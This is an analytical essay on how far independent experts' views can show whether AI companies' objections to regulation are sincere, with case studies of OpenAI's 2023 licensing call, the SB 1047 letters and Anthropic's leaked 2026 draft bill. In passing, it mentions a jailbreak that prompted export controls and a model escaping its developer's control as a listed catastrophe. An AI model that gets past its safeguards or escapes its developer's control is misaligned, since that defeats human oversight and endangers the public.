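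In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly concluded the new treatment was better while the policymakers became almost certain it was worse. Every result the policymakers saw was genuine. Policymakers were harder to mislead when they heard from a larger share of the scientists. But adding scientists while each policymaker still listened to the same number often helped the propagandist, who then had more misleading results to choose from.

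The propagandist also depended on small studies. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, it will succeed in less than half of patients in about 26% of ten-patient trials, but in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials with 1,000 patients. Much of the evidence on AI policy consists of small surveys, comparisons with other industries and untested arguments, so a company looking for favourable material has plenty to choose from. A survey that samples the field properly is a better guide to what share of experts object than anything a company has selected.

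Well-meaning people can distort that share too. Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a journalist who always reports one result for each side, and found that the policymakers were slower to accept the truth as a result. Similarly, if experts are split 95 to 5, a congressional hearing with one supporter and one critic makes them look evenly divided. Someone who judged by the hearing would put the chance that an objecting company is sincere at 34%, when the real split implies 5%.

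Companies can also pay to create doubt. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2011) describes how a small group of scientists with ties to industry and politics denied well-established findings about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. According to Weatherall and colleagues' summary of the tobacco history, the heads of six American companies agreed in December 1953 to fight science with science. They created a research committee, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that promoted favourable research and cast doubt on the rest. The industry did this although its own research had already linked smoking to health risks.

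This threatens the benchmark argument, because a company that can increase the number of experts who doubt a rule can make its objection look more sincere. If a campaign raised the share of experts opposing a rule from 10% to 30%, the estimated chance that an objecting company is sincere would rise from about 10% to 24%, even though the company's motives hadn't changed. Excluding experts with industry money would only partly solve the problem, because industry-funded research can persuade experts who never received industry money.

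The disagreement about AI regulation doesn't look like a simple repeat of the tobacco campaign. Many of the critics have no known funding from AI companies, and they disagree mostly about which rules would work. Tobacco companies, by contrast, cast doubt on a danger that their own research had found, as internal documents released through lawsuits in the 1990s showed. An AI company's internal documents would also be good evidence, since they could show whether its staff raised the same objection privately.

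Without such documents, people have to judge motives from public behaviour, which is much harder. Tran and colleagues suggest that industry calls for "evidence-based" AI policy may be a delaying tactic, because businesses cite relatively little evidence in their own comments to regulators. That is suspicious but far from conclusive, because a company may be relying on unpublished practical experience. Tran and colleagues also repeat political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's preferences doesn't by itself show that the group captured the regulator. Similarly, an objection that saves a company money doesn't by itself show bad faith.

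Tran and colleagues also found that trade associations and coalitions cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual businesses in comments of the same length. They suggest that companies may be leaving the more formal arguments to their associations. Anyone judging whether a company supports a rule should therefore check what its trade associations say. A company could endorse audits under its own name while paying dues to a group that opposes them.

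### When people believe what pays them

People can come to believe what it benefits them to say, so the division of companies into sincere and strategic used so far is incomplete. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions that randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a motion. The debaters became more confident in the side they had to argue, and their beliefs about the facts shifted towards it. Random assignment rules out the explanation that they chose the side they already believed. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

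A company's policy staff may argue for the same position for years, with their salaries at stake. This could make the effect stronger, though debating competitions can't show by how much. Staff also choose their employers, so some of them will have agreed with the company before they joined.

Goldman similarly says that experts' interests can make their opinions less accurate "even if sincere". He cites research on new cancer drugs in which only 5% of company-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by non-profits, though the company-sponsored researchers needn't have lied.

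"Sincere" is ambiguous because people can persuade themselves that their own objections are right. An executive may believe her objection even though she wouldn't have raised it if the rule had cost the company nothing. Her objection is then insincere by the definition used for the benchmark argument, but it isn't a lie.

The first example can also include companies that have persuaded themselves their objections are right. Suppose there are 1,000 sincere companies, 1,000 strategic ones and 1,000 that have persuaded themselves, and that 400, 950 and 900 of them object, respectively. About 18% of the objectors are then sincere in the strict sense, 42% are strategic and 40% have persuaded themselves. More than half of the objectors believe their objections, but fewer than one in five would still object if the rule cost them nothing.

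A reporter who knows an executive well may be able to tell whether she believes what she is saying. If she does, that would rule out the strategic group but not the self-persuaded one, so the chance of strict sincerity would rise only to about 31%. Knowing what the same people said before they joined the company, or before the rule applied to them, would help more.

### Sincere objections can still be wrong

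Suppose lawmakers knew that a company sincerely opposed a rule, and that 40% of independent experts opposed it too. The company would be in the same position as an honest expert in the minority. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether the objection was right.

The share of experts who object to a rule can help in judging a company's sincerity even when it is weak evidence that the rule is bad. Suppose 40% of experts oppose a rule only because they trust one famous scholar. That figure still accurately measures how common the opinion is among disinterested people, so it can serve as the benchmark for sincerity. But the experts' agreement is little more evidence against the rule than the scholar's opinion alone. Goldman adds that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and reached their opinions more independently. A bias that affects a whole field is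 even harder for outsiders to detect, because the experts they would ask about it may share it.

A strategic objection can also be right. A company defending its profits has reason to look for the best argument available, and it may find a real fault in a bill. If the company says an audit requires a test that doesn't exist, lawmakers can check whether the test exists without first judging the company's motives.

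Motives matter more when lawmakers can't check a claim and must take the company's word for it, for example about how long a new safeguard would take to build. Goldman suggests that past predictions may be the best guide in such cases. Most people can't work out the date of a distant eclipse, but anyone can see on the day whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Similarly, if a company predicts that a reporting law will force it to delay its models by six months, outsiders can't easily assess the claim in advance, but they can see how long the delay was once the law is in force. If the company's predictions are repeatedly wrong in the direction that saves it money, lawmakers should discount the next one, whether the company is lying or has persuaded itself.

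### When the argument is strongest

The benchmark argument is strongest when a company objects to the same design point as independent experts, for the same reasons, and supports the same remedy.

The first two conditions determine which experts to count. Suppose 40% of experts oppose a licensing bill, 35% because the tests are unreliable and 5% because they think AI needs no special rules. A company that opposes the bill because it wants no special rules can't claim the whole 40% as support. If a strategic company would also be likely to give that reason, the relevant share is about 5%.

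Matching the experts' reasons isn't enough, though, because a company can repeat them without spending anything. Supporting the alternative they recommend is better evidence of sincerity if that alternative is expensive. In the first example, 400 sincere and 950 strategic companies object to a rule. Suppose the experts who oppose the rule recommend an alternative that would cost a company nearly as much. If 70% of the sincere objectors support it but only 20% of the strategic ones do, its supporters include 280 sincere companies and 190 strategic ones. An objector that supports the alternative then has about a 60% chance of being sincere, compared with about 14% for one that doesn't.

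If the alternative imposed only a light burden, strategic companies would have little reason to oppose it. If 90% of them supported it, a company that also did so would have only about a 25% chance of being sincere. So it matters a lot whether the company supports the experts' remedy or a weaker one with the same name, such as an "independent audit" by an auditor it chooses.

Lawmakers can make this test harder to game by asking the company, before they amend the bill, which change would win its support. A company that says it objects only because the agency has no qualified testers should support the bill once the agency has hired them. If it instead raises a new objection that would also save it money, its original reason probably wasn't the main one.

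## Three cases in which companies and independent experts can be compared

Since 2023, AI companies and independent experts have both taken public positions on three proposals: a federal licence for powerful models, California's SB 1047 and Anthropic's draft federal bill. Nobody surveyed independent experts on the exact clauses in dispute, so the comparisons rest on what individuals wrote. Many of the people quoted at the time were campaigners, whose views are a poorer guide to disinterested opinion than those of scholars.

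### OpenAI's call for licences in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings. The agency would also enforce safety standards and could revoke licences. His reason was that the technology could "go quite wrong". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal soon afterwards.

Experts divided differently on each part of the proposal:

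- **Needing permission at all.** Gary Marcus supported this at the same hearing, whereas Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing wouldn't work. None of the three worked for a frontier developer.
- **A new agency with enforceable standards.** Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, agreed with both and called the proposal "two-thirds of the right idea".
- **Covering only the largest efforts.** Wheeler rejected this part, because it would give a few companies a "golden ticket" and leave everyone else without standards.

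So the experts were split, but nobody knows in what proportions. The 2023 survey of safety practices closed about a week before the hearing and had no question about licences. The 2023 licensing paper doesn't help either, because some of its contributors were from OpenAI.

The benchmark argument usually helps companies that oppose a rule, but it also applies to companies that support one. Whether a company's support is evidence of sincerity depends partly on how often a purely self-interested company would have supported the rule. Wheeler called a licence an "anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment", and if he was right, OpenAI had a selfish reason to want one. Suppose 60% of experts and 90% of self-interested market leaders favoured licences. OpenAI's support would then lower the probability that it was sincere from 50% to 40%. If licences would have hurt market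 leaders, and only 30% of the self-interested ones favoured them, OpenAI's support would instead raise that probability from 50% to 67%.

It isn't clear which of these is closer to the truth. In a post that month, OpenAI said that projects below a significant capability threshold should be free of licences and audits, so it probably wasn't trying to burden small start-ups with paperwork. But it could still have wanted to keep new rivals from building frontier models. People at the leading companies did worry about competition. Wheeler quotes a warning in a leaked Google email that "We have no moat" against cheap open models.

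Altman's request also risked very little for OpenAI, because Congress was nowhere near passing a licensing law. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may have sincerely changed his mind. But independent experts had published arguments for both positions by then, so he could have cited some of them either time. His reversal is better evidence of how committed OpenAI was to licensing than the disagreement among experts is.

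### The letters about SB 1047

SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Early versions would have let California's attorney general seek penalties from a developer before any harm occurred. In their letters in the summer of 2024, the four companies objected to quite different things.

| Company | Position | Main objections | Aimed at |
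|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments in July, gave cautious support in August | Penalties before harm, and a new state agency | Particular clauses |
| OpenAI | Opposed | The federal government should regulate frontier AI, not the states | Any state law |
| Meta | Opposed | Risk to open models, missing technical standards, differing state rules | Both |
| Google | Opposed | Some duties weren't technically feasible, and careful developers could still face penalties | Particular clauses |

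The experts' public statements were mostly about the bill as a whole. In August, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, the best-known academic opponent, warned that making developers responsible for other people's misuse and requiring a way to shut models down would damage open-source work and university research.

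A standard that excludes shareholders could rule out a famous expert on each side. Hinton and Li both invested in the AI developer Cohere in 2021, and would fail the standard if they still held those shares in 2024. Li had also founded a start-up, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Hinton had worked at Google until 2023. Bengio, Russell and Lessig were university professors who did not work for a frontier developer.

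Neither side's statement is much help in judging Anthropic's main objection, which was to enforcement before harm occurred. Supporters may have backed the bill despite that clause, and Li was worried about other clauses. Gabriel Weil's work that year is closer to Anthropic's position. He also doubted that officials knew which precautions to require, and preferred to make developers pay when things went wrong. But the liability rules he wanted would have cost Anthropic far more than its own proposal, so Anthropic couldn't cite him in support of that proposal.

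Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence. In July it told lawmakers which changes it wanted, and in August they removed most of the power to seek penalties before harm occurred and dropped the proposed agency. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although it wasn't certain. If the company had only been looking for excuses, it could have raised a new objection.

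Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his own account in a statement, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He says he worked on the bill many hours a day for several weeks, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and tried to talk other companies out of opposing it. He also says that one investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright, and that he phoned the governor after the company's letter of support.

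However, Amodei also says in the same account that the company concluded early on that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral, and that Anthropic wasn't yet large enough to count. The large companies stayed opposed. By his reasoning, then, Anthropic probably expected the bill to fail when it offered its support, and a company risks little by supporting a bill it expects to fail. But several weeks of a chief executive's time is a substantial commitment, so on balance Anthropic's conduct seems to count somewhat in its favour.

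OpenAI's letter is easier to judge because, as Wiener pointed out, it didn't criticise a single provision of the bill. Its objection would apply to any state safety law, however well drafted, so Li's worries about open models can't support it. Some independent people also opposed state regulation in general, but often because they wanted less regulation everywhere, whereas OpenAI said it wanted federal rules. In March 2025 the company proposed that the federal government offer AI companies relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation, which is much weaker than the licences it had asked for in 2023.

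Meta's worry about open models matched a reason that independent scholars gave. But Brookings notes that Meta had built its corporate strategy around releasing its LLaMa models, so Meta would almost certainly have raised the worry even if it cared only about its own interests. Meta kept opposing the bill after lawmakers limited the shutdown duty to copies still under the developer's control. That doesn't prove the worry was a pretext, since Meta had other objections, including liability for what people did with modified copies.

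Lawmakers could have directly checked Google's claim that some duties weren't feasible. If no developer knew how to carry out a duty, the clause imposing it was faulty, whatever Google's motives were.

### Anthropic's draft bill and its critics

Four people supplied much of the press criticism of Anthropic's leaked draft, and they aren't equally independent. Charlie Bullock of LawAI is the closest to a disinterested scholar. Nathan Calvin is general counsel at Encode, which campaigns for AI safety rules. Nat Purser works at AVERI, the auditing institute, which has an interest in how the law treats auditors. Zvi Mowshowitz is an independent writer. Hashim also links to criticism from the tort scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, but doesn't report which clauses Ramakrishnan objected to.

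A few days after the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, published a reply that conceded some points. Mowshowitz (2026) answered it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

#### Evaluators who certify themselves

Under the draft, evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence, and the department could never set standards for them. Bullock expected auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits, and the experts in the thresholds survey much preferred accredited auditors.

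The most telling comparison is with Anthropic's own earlier position. In June, four months before the leak, the company published a framework for federal law. According to The Decoder, it would have required developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them (presumably apart from the fee), and it included a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't pick a lenient one. Anthropic therefore already shared Bullock's concern and had proposed a remedy.

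In 凤凰网's translation, Amodei says that the draft was only meant to turn the June framework into legal language, and that Anthropic advocates the same things in private as in public. This is hard to reconcile with the two texts' provisions on evaluators. Carelessness is one possible explanation, since Amodei calls the draft a quick, pragmatic attempt, takes responsibility for its mistakes and says he hadn't read it. Still, Anthropic can't cite disagreement among experts to defend a clause that is weaker than its own proposal. Cimino said that a revised draft would make it clearer that states can help set evaluators' standards.

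#### A court order to block a model

Hashim reports that under the draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators and have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

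That omission could matter a lot. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster in the next month, and blocking it for that month would cost the developer and its users $1 billion. The expected harm from leaving the model available is $5 billion, five times the cost of blocking it. But under the draft's explicit instructions, the judge would consider only the $1 billion.

Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that the government never uses it. He wanted courts to be able to act on AI as quickly as they can on urgent workplace or chemical dangers. Mowshowitz answered that under workplace safety law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the company. He also thinks AI needs faster action than ordinary hazards, because some mistakes could be permanent.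 He would let the government block the model and let the company challenge the decision in court soon afterwards.

The June export controls on its models had given Anthropic a reason to fear that officials would abuse their power, though it isn't clear that they did so in this case. According to Techdirt, a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards, prompted the controls, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, tipped off the government.

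Independent writers have voiced the same fear of abuse about other measures. Adam Conner wanted judicial review of any presidential power to restrict models, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry about governments deciding who may build AI. Even Mowshowitz accepts a quick challenge in court. So there is wide support for letting courts check the power, but disagreement over whether the government must win in court before it can act, how much weight the judge gives the government's judgement, and which harms the judge considers. A fear of abuse supports judicial review but doesn't by itself justify the draft's position on those three points.

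The draft might not have protected Anthropic from the export controls the government used against it in June. Cimino said the draft wouldn't replace export controls, but Stanciuc reports that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, and it isn't clear how both can be true. If Cimino is right, the court requirement would have restrained ordinary safety enforcement but not the export controls that had hurt the company.

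Amodei later offered a different argument, that an agency that can block any model it likes doesn't have to follow a disciplined process and may approve models too easily. He says an agency that must justify its decisions to a court tends to be more rigorous. He admits that his position looks self-serving and that Anthropic isn't unbiased, but asks critics not to dismiss it for that reason, because the company has learned from training and releasing models how rules may work in practice.

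Carpenter and Ezell's history of the FDA partly counts against his argument, since the FDA can keep a drug off the market without first going to court and still requires companies to collect more evidence than they otherwise would. But the FDA bases its decisions on trial results, which is very different from having unlimited discretion. Published standards and appeals could constrain an AI regulator in a similar way without requiring the government to win in court before it acts.

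#### Preemption of state law

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that Congress shouldn't preempt state law unless it passed a law at least as strong as the company's framework. The federal draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, even though its rules for evaluators were weaker than the framework's. By the company's test, the draft shouldn't have preempted state rules on evaluators.

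Like Anthropic's draft, the bipartisan House draft that Roll Call covered in June included some preemption, and Hashim says Anthropic's version mostly resembled the FRONTIER Act's. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law. Purser objected that a law that overrides state rules should at least set up a federal system that can change over time.

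Bullock had already called the June House draft net-negative because its preemption was too sweeping. His criticism addresses a specific design point more directly than any other independent expert's view in this episode, and it goes against the company. Cimino conceded that the language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also pointed out that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a bill that doesn't limit state or federal regulation. That may be a good reason to offer them preemption, but it concerns winning votes, so an expert's view on whether preemption is wise can't support or undermine it.

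A promise to revise is easy to make, so a letter to Governor Newsom later that month is better evidence. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted California to be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. The leaked draft would have ruled out this power, which the state could use against Anthropic itself.

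#### The harm threshold

The danger had to reach the threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and it had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Cimino said the threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz replied that such thresholds had always been a political compromise and that the balance of power had since changed.

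Cimino was right about the numbers, but California's SB 53 uses them to help define the catastrophic risks that companies have to assess and write about, while the draft uses them to determine when the government may stop a model. A high threshold does less damage in a reporting law, since a company that leaves a smaller risk out of its report can still face other rules. If the threshold for blocking a model is too high, officials may be unable to intervene in a serious attack. During the attack on Hugging Face, for example, they couldn't have asked for an order unless they could show that something far worse was imminent.

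California's figure isn't an independent benchmark either. An earlier bill, SB 1047, used $500 million. Amodei says the sponsors of SB 53 had to compromise so that at least one large company besides Anthropic wouldn't oppose it. He doesn't say whether the threshold was part of that compromise, but companies helped shape the law that Cimino cited. A threshold from a survey of disinterested experts would be much better support.

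#### What Anthropic has said since

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing the frontier. In his statement of 7 December, he added that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that dangerous findings should be grounds for delaying or stopping a release. He also admitted that the leaked draft's preemption was too broad and that the company shouldn't have made the text look like a complete bill.

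These positions are much stricter than the draft, but the timing makes them harder to interpret. Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress, and a company that expects tougher rules has a reason to help write them. But Amodei had already called for embedded evaluators and a slower pace in September, before the leak and the elections, and Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

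A slower pace might also suit a company that is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies political communication at George Washington University, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine. As with OpenAI and licences, a company's support for a rule is weak evidence of sincerity if the rule could protect its lead.

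Amodei says Anthropic will support bills or propose amendments depending on how well the bills fit his principles, and that people will soon be able to judge for themselves. The SAFE AI Act would be a good test because using embedded evaluators and leaving stronger state laws in place closely fit two of his principles, but the Act's liability rule could be expensive for Anthropic. The MONITOR Act is a less useful test because Anthropic could oppose its approval requirement and still be consistent with what it has said about courts.

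| Case and design point | What independent experts thought | Was the comparison informative? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: licences for the largest models | Split, in unknown proportions | Barely, because licences might have protected OpenAI and asking for them cost little |
| Anthropic, 2024: penalties before harm | Weil shared the reason but wanted a costlier remedy | Somewhat, but the company's support for the amended bill shows more |
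| OpenAI, 2024: any state safety law | Li objected to particular clauses instead | Yes, because her objections don't support OpenAI's |
| Meta, 2024: effect on open models | Li and some other scholars agreed | A little, since Meta's business gave it the same reason |
| Google, 2024: infeasible duties | Not clearly matched to the same clauses | No, and lawmakers could check the claim directly |
| Anthropic, 2026: self-certified evaluators | Bullock objected, and surveyed experts preferred accreditation | Yes, against the draft, as is the company's own June framework |
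| Anthropic, 2026: court order before blocking | Several shared the fear of abuse, and Conner wanted judicial review | Partly, because this supports a role for courts but not the draft's other hurdles |
| Anthropic, 2026: preemption | Bullock had opposed a similarly broad clause | Yes, against the draft, and the company gave ground |
| Anthropic, 2026: harm threshold | Not measured for a power to block models | No, because California uses the same numbers for a different purpose |
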